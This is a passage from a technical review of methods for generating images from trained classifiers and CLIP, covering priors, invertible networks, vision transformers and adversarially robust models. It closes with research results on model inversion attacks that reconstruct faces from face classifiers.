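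The generator fits natural images faster than noise, but it can fit noise too if the fitting runs long enough, so one has to stop early. On nine noisy colour photographs, Ulyanov and colleagues stopped after 1,800 steps and scored 29.22 decibels (higher is better). Averaging the outputs of the last steps over two runs raised this to 31.00, close to the 31.42 of a leading denoising method that also needed no training. When they restored a heavily compressed photograph, the result was clean after 2,400 steps, but by 50,000 steps the generator had also reproduced the compression damage.

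*The Spectral Bias of the Deep Image Prior* (Chakrabarty and Maji, 2019) found that the convolutional layers fit coarse patterns before fine ones, so stopping training early acts as a blur filter. *Denoising and Regularization via Exploiting the Structural Bias of Convolutional Generators* (2019) proves that gradient descent fits a simple untrained generator to natural images faster than to noise.

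If convolution favours natural images, one might expect the same benefit from a convolutional classifier. The difference is in what the search adjusts. Let g be the direction in which the pixels should change. A search on the pixels moves the image by ηg, where η is the step size. A search on the generator's weights moves it by approximately

$$\Delta x \approx \eta\, J J^{\top} g, \qquad J = \frac{\partial f_\theta(z)}{\partial \theta}$$

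The matrix JJᵀ, which depends on the generator's architecture and current weights, amplifies some patterns and suppresses others. In a convolutional generator, it favours coarse patterns. A search that changes a classifier's input pixels directly has no such matrix. The classifier's convolutions shape g, but each pixel can still change separately, and fine patterns build up from step to step.

Ulyanov and colleagues used an untrained generator to invert AlexNet. They searched for an image that gave the same activations in a chosen layer as a given photograph, adjusting the generator's weights instead of the pixels. They judged the results to look at least as natural as those from a network trained to invert AlexNet. The generator's architecture made the images look natural, but their content came from the photograph's activations, which a search for a class doesn't have. The architecture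 doesn't supply knowledge of objects either. The method filled in missing regions by continuing the surrounding textures, and they didn't expect it to fill in something like a missing face.

### Inverting a classifier exactly

When a search for inputs that a classifier assigns to a class produces noise, the search method may be at fault, or the classifier may assign too wide a range of inputs to the class. An invertible network makes it possible to tell these explanations apart, because one can compute the input that produces a given output without searching.

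Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, built an ImageNet classifier of this kind. It turns an image of D numbers into D other numbers without losing information. The classification depends only on the first 1,000 outputs, the logits z_s, and not on the rest, z_n. Its error rate was 29.5%, between VGG19's 28.7% and ResNet-18's 30.4%, so it was competitive for its time.

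They took the logits from one image and the unused numbers from another, and ran the network backwards:

$$x = F^{-1}(z_s, \tilde z_n)$$

The resulting images looked close to natural and showed the content of the image that had supplied the unused numbers. But the network gave each one exactly the same probabilities for all 1,000 classes as the image that had supplied the logits. This method could pair almost any picture with any set of logits, on both MNIST and ImageNet.

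No search was used, so the wrong content comes from the network itself. For a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, fixing 1,000 logits leaves 149,528 numbers free to vary, and nothing in ordinary training makes the images that share those logits belong to one class. A better sampler that used only the logits would have the same problem.

The images didn't look like noise because the unused numbers came from a real image, so the experiment doesn't measure how many of the accepted images are noise. It does show that a sampler lacks a rule for choosing z_n to go with a given z_s. Jacobsen and colleagues note that if the two were independent in real data, mixing them would give true samples from the data distribution, but they were far from independent. A new classifier trained only on the unused numbers was more accurate than the original one, so the numbers that the original classifier ignored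 contained much of the information about the class.

Invertible networks are unusual, so Jacobsen and colleagues also tested an ordinary ResNet-152, and found the same weakness by using a gradient search to make one image's logits match another's. They then retrained the invertible network on MNIST with additional loss terms, including one that penalised information about the class in the unused numbers. Swapping those numbers now changed the style of a digit but not which digit it was, and since the architecture was the same, the problem lay in the original loss.

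### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

Vision transformers have no max pooling, and their patches don't overlap, so their gradients might be smoother and their samples better. Muzellec and colleagues found that filtering out fine patterns improved explanations of a transformer's decisions less than it improved explanations of convolutional networks' decisions, which they attribute partly to the transformer's smoother gradients. *Improving Vision Transformers by Revisiting High-frequency Components* (2022) reports that ViT-B classifies ordinary photographs better than a ResNet-50 (82.0% against 79.8%) but does worse when only the fine detail of the image remains. This may be because stacked attention layers act as a blur filter.

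A network that uses fine detail poorly can still be confident about static. In the evolutionary experiments of Gupta, Adami and Dolson, ViT-B/16 was far more confident about static than the convolutional AlexNet, but the two networks were developed too many years apart for the comparison to isolate the effect of architecture.

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) ran the same searches on five networks trained on ImageNet and used CLIP to classify each resulting image. The Fourier search raises the class logit by adjusting the image's frequency components. MACO, a later variant, fixes the strength of each frequency to that of typical photographs. The paper's own method, also called VITAL, instead matches the network's internal activations to those of real photographs. The table shows the share of images that CLIP classified correctly.

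| Network | Fourier search | MACO | VITAL | Real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 6.7% | 12.9% | 66.6% | 69.1% |
| DenseNet-121 | 4.9% | 9.3% | 58.7% | 70.6% |
| ConvNeXt | 2.8% | 7.2% | 63.5% | 65.7% |
| ViT-L/16 | 1.7% | 3.9% | 68.2% | 64.8% |
| ViT-L/32 | 10.3% | 17.5% | 56.0% | 65.8% |

In the Fourier and MACO searches, ViT-L/16 did worse than all three convolutional networks and ViT-L/32 did better. The two transformers differ mainly in patch size, which evidently matters as much as the choice between convolution and attention. ViT-L/32's high score may also be partly due to the test, because the version of CLIP that judged the images is also a transformer with 32-pixel patches and may respond to the same patterns. The choice of search made a much larger difference than the choice of network. VITAL, which gets much of its help from real photographs, raised the share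 on ViT-L/16 from 1.7% to 68.2%.

Other recent comparisons favour convolutional networks. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, ran a Fourier search on three convolutional networks and ViT-B/16. All four produced red and black spots for "ladybug". MobileNet, the smallest convolutional network, repeated the insect several times, while the transformer's images were more diffuse and lacked clear outlines. Zhu and Cangelosi judged the images by eye, and the transformer had about 20 times as many weights as MobileNet.

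Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, started from nearly uniform grey images and changed them until a chosen layer had the same activations as for a real photograph. When they matched a late layer of a single network, either VGG19 or ViT-B, the result was unrecognisable. They then made one image match the activations of several networks at once. Matching four convolutional networks gave recognisable images, but matching four transformers did not. All the networks were trained on ImageNet, though they differed in size and design. Other networks, not people, scored how recognisable the images were. Images from a set of adversarially trained convolutional networks also had a repeating checkerboard pattern in bright areas such as the sky, which Lukas and colleagues attribute to overlapping convolutions.

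None of these studies ran a plain pixel search on both a convolutional network and a transformer of similar size trained in the same way. Convolutional networks also helped make some published images from transformers clearer. *Patch Rebirth* (2025), for example, uses batch normalisation from a convolutional network to produce its images of what a transformer has learned.

A transformer may retain much of a picture even when the image obtained from it is poor. *Understanding Transformer-Based Vision Models via Modular Feature Inversion* (2024) describes networks that are trained to reconstruct images from a transformer's internal activations. They recover many features of the original, even from intermediate layers. In convolutional networks, the gradient seems to contain more of the picture than is visible in it. In *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference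 in CNN Classifiers*, Shu (2026) sent the last activations for a photograph backwards through four convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. The raw result had a structural similarity to the photograph of at most 0.05, where 1 is a perfect match. Shu then applied a learned scale and offset to each channel of the backward signal between stages, with no spatial filters, and the similarity rose to between 0.35 and 0.43.

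## Can a better search draw realistic images from an ordinary classifier?

A better search can draw recognisable images from an ordinary classifier, but all the methods that do this add an image prior, which is an assumption about what images look like. The classifier mostly determines what the images show, though much of their realism comes from the prior. The published tests don't check whether such a search returns each kind of image as often as it occurs in the data.

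### The gradient that ordinary search leaves out

Taking the logarithm of Bayes' rule and then the gradient gives

$$\nabla_x \log p(x \mid y=c) = \nabla_x \log p(x) + \nabla_x \log p(y=c \mid x)$$

The overall frequency of the class doesn't depend on the image, so it drops out of the gradient. Ordinary search follows only the classifier's gradient, ∇ log p(y=c | x). Nguyen and colleagues, in their Plug and Play framework, describe earlier attempts to improve the search as different substitutes for the missing gradient, ∇ log p(x).

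The simplest substitute shrinks every pixel value slightly at each step:

$$x_{t+1} = (1-\lambda)\, x_t + \nabla_x \log p(y=c \mid x_t)$$

The penalty on large pixel values that Simonyan and colleagues used amounts to assuming that images follow a Gaussian centred on the average image. This assumption limits an image's contrast but not its pattern. Subtracting the average image from a photograph and shuffling the remaining pixel values produces static with exactly the same probability under the Gaussian.

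Later searches blurred the image between steps, penalised differences between neighbouring pixels (total variation), or shifted the image at random. These methods favour smooth images but contain no information about objects. *Plug & Play Generative Networks* notes in its supplementary materials that none of these searches adds noise the way a sampler would, so any variety comes from the starting image, and the results tend to converge on a few patterns.

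The framework also offers a reason why Simonyan and colleagues got poorer images by maximizing the class probability than by maximizing the logit. The gradient of a probability p equals p times the gradient of log p, so it almost vanishes when the class starts out very improbable. Following the gradient of log p avoids this problem.

### Learning the prior from photographs

One can also learn ∇ log p(x) from data. A denoising autoencoder is a network trained to remove noise from images. If it turns an image x into R(x), and the training noise had standard deviation σ, then

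$$\nabla_x \log p(x) \approx \frac{R(x) - x}{\sigma^2}$$

because removing noise moves an image towards more probable ones. Nguyen and colleagues combined such a network with a classifier and ran the search on pixels. The images grew blurry and changed only slightly over hundreds of steps.

They had much more success with a generator, a network that turns a code of 4,096 numbers into an image. The search then changes this code instead of the pixels. They had trained the generator on ImageNet to rebuild photographs from AlexNet's internal activations, so most of what it produces looks at least somewhat like a photograph. Adding a learned prior over the codes made the images more varied. Inception, a separate classifier, assigned 59.6% of the resulting images to the intended class, compared with 76.1% of real photographs. Images of the same class still resembled each other more than real photographs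 do. Their average structural similarity was 0.23, compared with 0.10 for real photographs.

The results depended on the balance between the two gradients. The search for a planetarium stayed on one picture when the prior over codes had no weight, and moved to unrelated pictures when the prior had too much.

Nguyen and colleagues tested how much the classifier contributed by keeping the generator and swapping in a classifier trained on 205 kinds of scene. The search produced alleys and hotel rooms, which are not categories in the generator's training set. When they used a captioning network instead, the search did badly on people and giraffes, which are also missing from the generator's training categories, and it sometimes returned unrecognisable images that scored highly for the caption. So the classifier determined the content, within the limits of what the generator could draw. The learned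 prior didn't remove every fooling image.

In *Traditional Classification Neural Networks are Good Generators*, Wang and Torr (2022) made the stronger claim that ordinary classifiers "have learned the data distribution". Their search passed the image through a masked autoencoder, a network trained on photographs to fill in hidden patches, before feeding it to the classifier. The resulting images were detailed and varied, but removing the autoencoder made them meaningless, so the classifier alone can't account for their realism.

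Wang and Torr also reported a Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) of 6.88, better than several trained generators. To make the images more varied, they added a loss that matched the mean and variance of the classifier's features to those of real photographs of each class. FID also compares the means and variances of features, so the score partly measures something close to what the search optimised.

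### Exaggerated maxima and typical samples

Even with a good prior, a search for the maximum can return an atypical image. Xu, Acuña and Duvenaud, in *Generating Class-conditional Images with Gradient-based Inference*, studied this with the earlier version of the generator search, which has only a simple Gaussian prior over codes. Maximising the class probability times the prior produced over-saturated images that exaggerated the class, which they called "super-stimuli". The original method avoided these by clipping each number in the code to the range typical of real images of that class.

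Replacing the maximisation with Langevin sampling of the code, including the step that rejects some moves, gave images that looked natural without clipping. The images also included things that tend to appear alongside the object, such as a sunset with a beacon or other make-up with lipstick.

Some of the improvement may come from running more steps, since sampling took 6,000 and the original search took 200. Xu and colleagues found that running the maximisation for several thousand steps also made clipping unnecessary. They scored the images using a network trained to tell real images from generated ones, and the results didn't clearly favour sampling. The average log-probability of being real (higher is better) was −5.53 for Langevin samples with clipping, −6.00 for clipped maxima and −9.79 for Langevin samples without clipping.

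### Direct Ascent Synthesis

All of these methods rely on a second network that has learned from photographs. Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, removed it. They searched for an image whose CLIP vector points in the same direction as that of a prompt. They didn't adjust the pixels directly. They wrote the image as a sum of layers P_r, each with r × r pixels:

$$x = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\tanh\Big(\sum_{r} \mathrm{resize}_{224}(P_r)\Big)$$

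The layers range from a single pixel, which sets the overall colour, to the full 224 × 224. The resize function enlarges each layer to full size, and tanh keeps every pixel value between 0 and 1. The search works as follows:

1. Build the image with a margin, at 336 × 336 pixels, so that it can move by up to 56 pixels in any direction without running out of picture.
2. Make 32 copies. Shift each one by a random amount, crop it to 224 × 224, and add random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to its pixels.
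3. Compute the cosine similarity between each copy's vector and the prompt's vector, using up to three CLIP models, and combine the gradients.
4. Change all the layers at once to raise the similarity, and repeat for 100 steps.

This takes seconds on a single graphics processor. The results include images of volcanic eruptions in Iceland, winter nights in Cambridge and recognisable national flags. Fort and Whitaker usually adjusted the prompt. CLIP also responds to written words, so they subtracted a multiple of the similarity to "Optical Character Recognition" to stop the search from spelling out the prompt in the picture. For some images they added phrases such as "volumetric lighting".

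They tested the parts of the method by removing them. A search on plain pixels gave the usual noise-like pattern. Adding shifts, pixel noise and three models, but not the layers, gave an image with some structure that was still incoherent. Only the complete method gave a coherent picture. They showed one image for each version and no measurements, but other researchers saw a similar effect from random changes to the image. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) reports that a plain search on ordinary CLIP mainly produced noise, but that the same model could yield meaningful images when the search optimised many altered copies together.

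### Why the layers suppress fine noise

Let g be the gradient with respect to the pixels, and let U_r be the matrix that enlarges layer r to full size. If one ignores the tanh, a step of size η changes the image by

$$\Delta x = \eta \sum_r U_r U_r^{\top} g$$

This has the same form as a step with the untrained generator of the deep image prior, and it also favours coarse patterns. One value in a small layer controls about (224/r)² pixels of the image. It adds up the gradients of all those pixels and passes the total back to each of them, so gradients that agree over a large area produce a large change, and gradients that alternate from pixel to pixel cancel. A layer of r × r pixels also can't hold a pattern with more than r/2 waves across the image. With one layer at every resolution, the search therefore multiplies a pattern with k waves by roughly

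$$A(k) \approx \sum_{r=2k}^{224} \left(\frac{224}{r}\right)^2$$

This comes to about 6,500 for 4 waves, 570 for 32 waves, and 1 for the finest possible pattern of 112 waves.

Over most of this range, A(k) falls roughly as 1/k. If the gradient were random noise of equal strength at every scale, one step would produce an image whose power (strength squared) falls roughly as 1/k². Photographs have about the same spectrum, usually written 1/f². Fort and Whitaker measured this spectrum in a generated image and took it as a sign that their prior steers the search towards natural images. By this calculation, the layers would produce roughly that spectrum from noise alone, so it supports their account of the prior but is weak evidence about what CLIP has learned.

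The shifts and pixel noise also help by averaging the gradient over many nearby images. A fine pattern that raises the similarity only at one exact position mostly cancels out, since the average of 32 unrelated gradients is about 5.7 times weaker than a single one. Using three models has a similar effect, because the gradients from the other two do little to reinforce a pattern that exploits a quirk of one model.

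The search could still produce static. The sum includes a layer at full resolution, so the search could in principle reach any image that a plain pixel search could. The layers only make coarse patterns grow much faster, and the search stops after 100 steps. Fort and Whitaker say they lack a complete theory of why this works so well.

### Does the realism come from the network or the prior?

Fort and Whitaker conclude that "seeds of generation are hidden in all discriminative models", meaning models trained to classify or match images rather than produce them. They think these models already contained the knowledge needed to generate images, but researchers lacked a good way to extract it.

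One can object that the prior, rather than CLIP, makes the images realistic. Salvatore and colleagues found that the images CLIP accepts for a prompt are almost all noise, and Fort and Whitaker themselves draw the images that match a prompt as a region containing both recognisable pictures and noise. A search that prefers smooth images will end at a smooth image in that region. CLIP scores the noisy images just as highly, so it hasn't learned that they are unrealistic.

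But a preference for smooth images doesn't explain what the images show. The layers, shifts and noise are the same for every prompt and only the target vector changes, so the difference between a picture of a volcano and a picture of Cambridge has to come from CLIP.

*What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?* (Kazemi, Chegini and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study, supports this reply. It used a simpler prior that combined total variation, random changes to the image, and a resolution that rose from 64 to 224 pixels during the search. The prompt "A big dog chasing a small kitten" produced a big kitten chasing a small dog. CLIP is known to treat a prompt much like a bag of separate words, and a smoothness prior could not have swapped the sizes.

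They also ran the same search on CLIP models with the same architecture but different training data. For the name of one actress, a safety filter flagged 80 of 100 images as explicit when they used OpenAI's CLIP, but only 11 of 100 with a model trained on a public dataset of about two billion images. CLIP models trained on 12 or 15 million images produced much poorer pictures than one trained on 400 million.

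In *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026) varied the network's contribution more directly. Fort is a co-author, so this isn't an independent replication. They applied Direct Ascent Synthesis to Gemma 3 4B, a language model that also accepts images. For a word such as "Jupiter", they recorded the activations at a chosen layer and searched for an image that produced similar activations there. Then they asked another model, GPT-5, to name what the image showed.

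At layer 1, GPT-5 recognised more than half of the animals and about 70% of the seasons when told the category. Knowing the category helps a good deal with seasons, since a random guess is then right a quarter of the time. Without the category, GPT-5 reliably recognised only animals. People would also find many of the images hard to recognise. At layers 15 and 20, recognition fell almost to zero in nearly every category, although the search used the same image prior.

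This may be because of how Gemma represents images. In a separate measurement, its middle-layer activations for the words "apple" and "orange" were more similar to those for white noise than to those for photographs of either fruit. A smoother search is unlikely to find realistic images where the network scores noise above photographs. A second model, InternVL 3 8B, did not show this pattern in its middle layers, so it may be peculiar to Gemma.

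These results make it hard to argue that the prior alone produces the realistic images, but they don't support a claim about all discriminative models. CLIP learned from hundreds of millions of captioned images, far more than an ordinary ImageNet classifier sees. Görgün and colleagues tested MACO, a search that gives every image a natural spectrum, on such classifiers. CLIP misclassified most of the resulting images, so a natural spectrum is evidently not enough for these classifiers. Fort and Whitaker also found that some CLIP models worked particularly badly, for no obvious reason.

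### A later test on 10,000 captions

*Implicit Inversion Turns CLIP into a Decoder* (D'Orazio, Briglia and colleagues, 2026) compared Direct Ascent Synthesis with other methods on 10,000 captions from MS-COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. The table gives the FID, where lower is better, and the Inception Score, which is higher when another classifier is confident about each image and the images cover many classes.

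| Method | FID | Inception Score |
|---|---|---|
| Direct Ascent Synthesis, one CLIP model | 161.8 | 5.7 |
| Kazemi and colleagues, one CLIP model | 140.1 | 4.8 |
| Direct Ascent Synthesis, three CLIP models | 121.6 | 8.4 |
| D'Orazio and colleagues, one CLIP model | 72.5 | 9.5 |
| Latent diffusion, a trained generator | 23.3 | 20.0 |

Direct Ascent Synthesis performed far worse than the trained generator. With one CLIP model, its FID was worse than the older search's, so the layers don't improve every measure. Using three models instead of one lowered the FID by about 40 points, although Fort and Whitaker described the benefit as marginal.

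D'Orazio and colleagues' method had a much better FID than Direct Ascent Synthesis, but it used real photographs. It finds a photograph whose caption resembles the prompt, blurs it, and fits a small network that computes each pixel's colour from its position. The search then adjusts that network's weights, from coarse detail to fine. An extra loss keeps the image's CLIP vector close to those of similar photographs. CLIP stays unchanged, so the improvement must come from the search and the photographs. Because D'Orazio and colleagues changed several parts at once, these figures don't separate the effect of the photographs from the effect of representing the image as a network.

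### Do the samples come up as often as they should?

FID compares whole collections of images, but it combines realism and variety in a single number. In this test, the captions also decided what each image should show, so the 10,000 captions would make the collection look varied even if the search always drew the same kind of kitchen for "a kitchen".

Fort and Whitaker show four images for each of two prompts as evidence of variety, which is too few to estimate frequencies. They also state no distribution that their search is meant to sample from. The search's randomness comes from the shifts and the pixel noise, and they chose the size of both to get good pictures, not to match any probability. The cosine similarity measures how well an image fits a text, not how common the image is.

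Kazemi and colleagues come closest to a count. They generated 100 images for each of several prompts and used a second CLIP model to label each image as a man or a woman. The model labelled 98 of the images for "A successful student in university" as men, 99 of those for a firefighter as men, and all 100 of those for a nurse in a children's ward as women.

They didn't compare these counts with the training data, which OpenAI has not released. The training photographs may be almost as lopsided, but a search for the highest-scoring image could produce the same counts from a much smaller imbalance. If 60% of the training photographs of students showed men, and CLIP therefore scored men slightly higher, the search could return an image of a man nearly every time.

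## Why do adversarially trained classifiers yield recognisable samples?

Adversarial training makes a classifier less sensitive to small changes in an image, including the faint patterns that gradient ascent builds up on ordinary classifiers. Plain gradient ascent can then produce recognisable objects without a separate image generator. Classifiers that are trained on noisy images and then smoothed show a similar effect, so training on adversarial attacks isn't essential. There are several explanations, but nobody has proved any of them for real networks. Robust training still doesn't teach a classifier how common different images are, and it usually lowers accuracy.

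### How adversarial training works

Ordinary training lowers the average loss on the training images. Adversarial training first looks for the small change δ to each image that raises the loss most, and then adjusts the weights θ to lower the loss on the changed image:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L(x+\delta,\, y;\, \theta)\Big]$$

The limit ε is small enough that the picture still shows the same thing. Nobody can solve the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so researchers approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD):

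1. Start from the training image plus a small random change.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and take a step of fixed length in that direction.
3. If the total change is now longer than ε, shrink it back to ε.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a few times with the weights frozen.
5. Update the weights once, using the loss on the changed image.

A common variant limits how much each pixel value can change instead of the total length of the change. In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) limited the total length to 3 for ImageNet photographs and took seven steps per image. Each image has 150,528 pixel values between 0 and 1, so a change of length 3 typically shifts each value by about two grey levels out of 255.

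For small ε, the worst change points along the gradient, so

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \epsilon\, \|\nabla_x L(x)\|$$

Adversarial training therefore acts roughly like a penalty on long input gradients. Ordinary training can leave random initial weights in place. These weights lengthen the input gradient, so an attack can exploit them, and adversarial training then reduces them.

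### Recognisable gradients and images

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, plotted the input gradients of ordinary and robust classifiers for digits and photographs. The ordinary classifiers' gradients looked like noise, while the robust classifiers' gradients followed edges and other visible features, even with no processing beyond rescaling and clipping for display. They then attacked both kinds of classifier, allowing much larger changes to the images than in training. Attacks on the ordinary classifiers produced noisy versions of the original image, but attacks on the robust ones often produced images that people could take for another class.

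Santurkar and colleagues used this to generate images. For each class, they fitted a Gaussian to the pixel values of its training images and drew a random seed image from it. They then took 60 gradient steps to lower the loss for that class, keeping the ImageNet images within a distance of 40 of their seeds. The classifier was a standard ResNet-50, and the search used no blurring, smoothness penalty or generator. The table gives Inception Scores, where higher is better. BigGAN and WGAN-GP are trained image generators.

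| Source of the images | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Training photographs | 11.2 | 331.9 |
| BigGAN | 9.22 | 233.1 |
| WGAN-GP | 8.4 | 11.6 |
| Robust classifier | 7.5 | 259.0 |

The robust classifier had a higher Inception Score than BigGAN on ImageNet, but a much worse FID (36.0 against 7.4). Santurkar and colleagues suspect that the Inception Score is biased towards their method, because images optimised against one classifier often raise the confidence of other classifiers too.

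The seeds also contributed, because they already had the average colours and coarse layout of their class. A search limited to a distance of 40 can't replace its seed entirely, since two images of random pixels at this size are about 158 apart. But the seeds alone showed no recognisable objects, and searches on ordinary classifiers don't add any.

The gradients of a robust classifier show whatever it uses to separate the classes, which need not be part of the object itself. Santurkar and colleagues trained robust classifiers on two classes, such as horses and zebras, and used them to turn photographs of one into the other. This generally worked, but one classifier seemed to associate horses with blue sky, and using it to turn zebras into horses failed.

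### Smoothing instead of attacks

Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, got similar images with randomised smoothing, which replaces a network's output with its average over many noisy copies of the image:

$$\hat f_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}_{u\sim N(0,\,\sigma^2 I)}\big[f(x+u)\big]$$

One study trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs with added Gaussian noise but no adversarial attack. During the search, the gradient was averaged over 20 noisy copies of the image. Starting from the same kind of seeds as Santurkar and colleagues used, the search produced images that resembled the chosen class but often lacked overall coherence. For example, a picture of a solar dish contained several overlapping dishes. With more noise, the classifier was more robust but less accurate, and the search tended to produce a single object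 instead of scattered parts.

Some of this improvement comes from the averaging, which shrinks a ripple of the form sin(k·x) in the network's output by a factor of exp(−σ²‖k‖²/2). With σ = 0.5 and ‖k‖ = 10, the ripple shrinks to about four millionths of its original height. But Zhu and colleagues later got recognisable images from noise-trained classifiers without averaging, so the training matters too.

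Zhu and colleagues describe random noise as a "blind" attack, which has to be larger than a targeted one to have the same effect. Consistent with this, noise with σ = 0.5 moves an ImageNet photograph a total distance of about 194, compared with 3 for the targeted attack, but typically only about 0.5 in any given direction.

### Many weak features or one strong one

Tsipras and colleagues suggest that ordinary classifiers rely on many features that are each barely related to the class, and that robust training removes them. In their simple model, each input has a label of +1 or −1, a first feature that equals the label 95% of the time, and, say, 10,000 weak features, each drawn from a Gaussian with standard deviation 1 and a mean of 0.04 times the label. A single weak feature is almost useless, but their average has the same sign as the label more than 99% of the time.

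An attacker who can change each feature by 0.08 can reverse the means of all the weak features, and their average then gives the wrong label more than 99% of the time. Tsipras and colleagues proved that in this example, a classifier with an error rate of δ on clean inputs is correct on at most a fraction 19δ of inputs under attack. A classifier that is 99% accurate on clean inputs is therefore at most 19% accurate under attack. A linear classifier trained adversarially instead learns to use the strong feature, which gives 95% accuracy with or without the attack.

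The input gradients differ in the same way. The ordinary classifier's gradient is spread over 10,000 features, so a search that follows it changes all of them slightly, while a search that follows the robust classifier's gradient changes only the strong feature. This would explain the recognisable images if the weak features of photographs are mostly faint textures and the strong ones are outlines and stripes.

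The model was designed to have this structure, so it doesn't show that photographs do. There is some evidence from MNIST, where an ordinary linear classifier gave weight even to pixels only weakly related to the label, and a robust one did not.

### Robustness off the data manifold

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, explain the effect geometrically. At a natural image x, split the gradient of an output f into a part along the data manifold and a part ∇ᵒᶠᶠf orthogonal to it. Adding a little Gaussian noise u to the image changes the output by about ∇f·u, and the average square of this change is proportional to ‖∇f‖². If u_off is the off-manifold part of the noise, then as the noise shrinks to zero,

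$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+u_{\text{off}})-f(x))^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+u)-f(x))^2\big]} \;\to\; \frac{\|\nabla^{\text{off}} f(x)\|^2}{\|\nabla f(x)\|^2}$$

The left side measures how much of the classifier's sensitivity to noise is off-manifold, and the right side is the off-manifold share of its squared gradient. So a classifier is robust off the manifold exactly when its gradient lies mostly along the manifold. This equivalence holds for any differentiable function, so the theorem restates the effect in a measurable form but doesn't explain why robust training produces it.

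A second theorem concerns the Bayes-optimal classifier, the best one possible given the true distributions. With equally common classes, its output is

$$p(y=c \mid x) = \frac{p(x\mid y=c)}{\sum_k p(x\mid y=k)}$$

The gradient of this expression is a weighted sum of the gradients of the class densities. Srinivas and colleagues argue that the class-density gradients lie along the data manifold, so the classifier's gradient does too. By the first theorem, this would make the classifier robust off the manifold. Because the class densities are zero or undefined there, they use a slightly noisy version of the data, like the one a diffusion model learns.

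They also argue that the gradient has no component along parts of the image unrelated to the class, such as the background in a simple cat-or-dog task, so it lies along what they call the signal manifold.

It is less clear why robust training would lead to such a classifier, since it penalises sensitivity in every direction. Srinivas and colleagues point out that the penalty splits into two parts:

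$$\lambda\|\nabla f\|^2 = \lambda\|\nabla^{\text{on}} f\|^2 + \lambda\|\nabla^{\text{off}} f\|^2$$

Training should reduce the second part first, because this does no harm on the training images, whereas reducing the first part makes real images harder to tell apart.

They tested this on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 networks, using a gradient penalty, randomised smoothing and adversarial training at many strengths. They used an autoencoder to estimate the directions of the manifold. Without robust training, the networks were more sensitive to off-manifold than to on-manifold noise. As robust training got stronger, off-manifold sensitivity fell while on-manifold sensitivity stayed about the same. At high strengths, on-manifold sensitivity also fell, and accuracy dropped sharply.

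They also compared the classifiers' gradients with the score of the data, estimated by a diffusion model. The perceptual similarity between the two rose with robustness, peaked at an intermediate strength and then fell. All three training methods gave this pattern, which is good evidence that off-manifold robustness and recognisable gradients occur together. This doesn't show that the gradients equal the score, because even a perfect classifier's gradient differs from the score and the similarity measure relied on AlexNet's features.

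The theory also does little to explain searches that start far from real images, since a gradient along the manifold can't remove off-manifold noise already in the starting image.

### The energy around real images

Zhu and colleagues explain the effect using the energy of an image with its correct label, which is the negative of that label's logit. In their measurements on CIFAR-10, attacks raised this energy and the weight updates that followed lowered it. They argue that many such updates create a flat region of low energy around the training images, so a search for low energy is more likely to end near real data. Ordinary energy-based training instead finds low-energy samples away from the data and raises their energy.

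Weight updates sometimes raised and sometimes lowered the energy of an image without its label, which corresponds to p(x). Zhu and colleagues suspected that this energy added noise to the search, and got better pictures of ships by following the logit alone instead of the class probability.

That improvement must come from how the network happened to train, because the softmax shift (adding the same function to every logit) doesn't change the adversarial loss either. Bojan and colleagues write that robust classifiers' gradients are hard to alter arbitrarily because the attack depends on them. This may hold in practice, but the objective doesn't guarantee it. A very fine ripple of tiny height could alter even the gradients of the class probabilities while barely changing the adversarial loss.

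Whether attacked images have high energy depends on which energy is measured. *Shedding More Light on Robust Classifiers under the lens of Energy-based Models* (Mirza, Briglia and colleagues, 2024) reports that attacks aimed at any wrong label, rather than a particular one, produce images with lower unlabelled energy than the originals. This is compatible with Zhu and colleagues' measurements. The loss is the labelled energy minus the unlabelled energy, so an attack can raise the loss by making the logit of a wrong class very large, which lowers the unlabelled energy.

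Srinivas and colleagues found that the gradients became less like the score once training also flattened the on-manifold directions. More flatness around real images therefore doesn't always help, and the energy account needs some limit on how flat the energy should be and in which directions.

### Reconstructing faces from robust classifiers

Recent work on privacy also links robustness to recognisable images. In a model inversion attack, an attacker uses a face classifier to reconstruct the faces of people in its training set. Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, ran such attacks on many classifiers. They searched the latent codes of StyleGAN-2, a trained image generator, so the realism of the faces comes largely from the generator. They used a separate classifier, the evaluator, to check whether each face matched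 the intended person.

The table shows results for ResNet-152 networks trained on FaceScrub, a collection of celebrity photographs. The two evaluators judged the same reconstructed faces.

| Training of the attacked classifier | Accuracy on new photographs | Faces matched by ordinary evaluator | Faces matched by robust evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.3% | 82.3% | 46.3% |
| Adversarial, weaker | 92.8% | 67.6% | 93.4% |
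| Adversarial, stronger | 89.1% | 43.0% | 90.1% |
| Deliberately made less robust | 94.1% | 5.8% | 4.2% |

The deliberately non-robust network was nearly as accurate as the ordinary one but almost impossible to invert, so accuracy alone doesn't make a classifier easy to invert. The results for adversarial training depend on the evaluator. Smith and colleagues don't treat either evaluator as definitive, but think the ordinary evaluator misses visible facial structure. The input gradients of the adversarially trained networks traced the eyes, nose, mouth and outline of the face.

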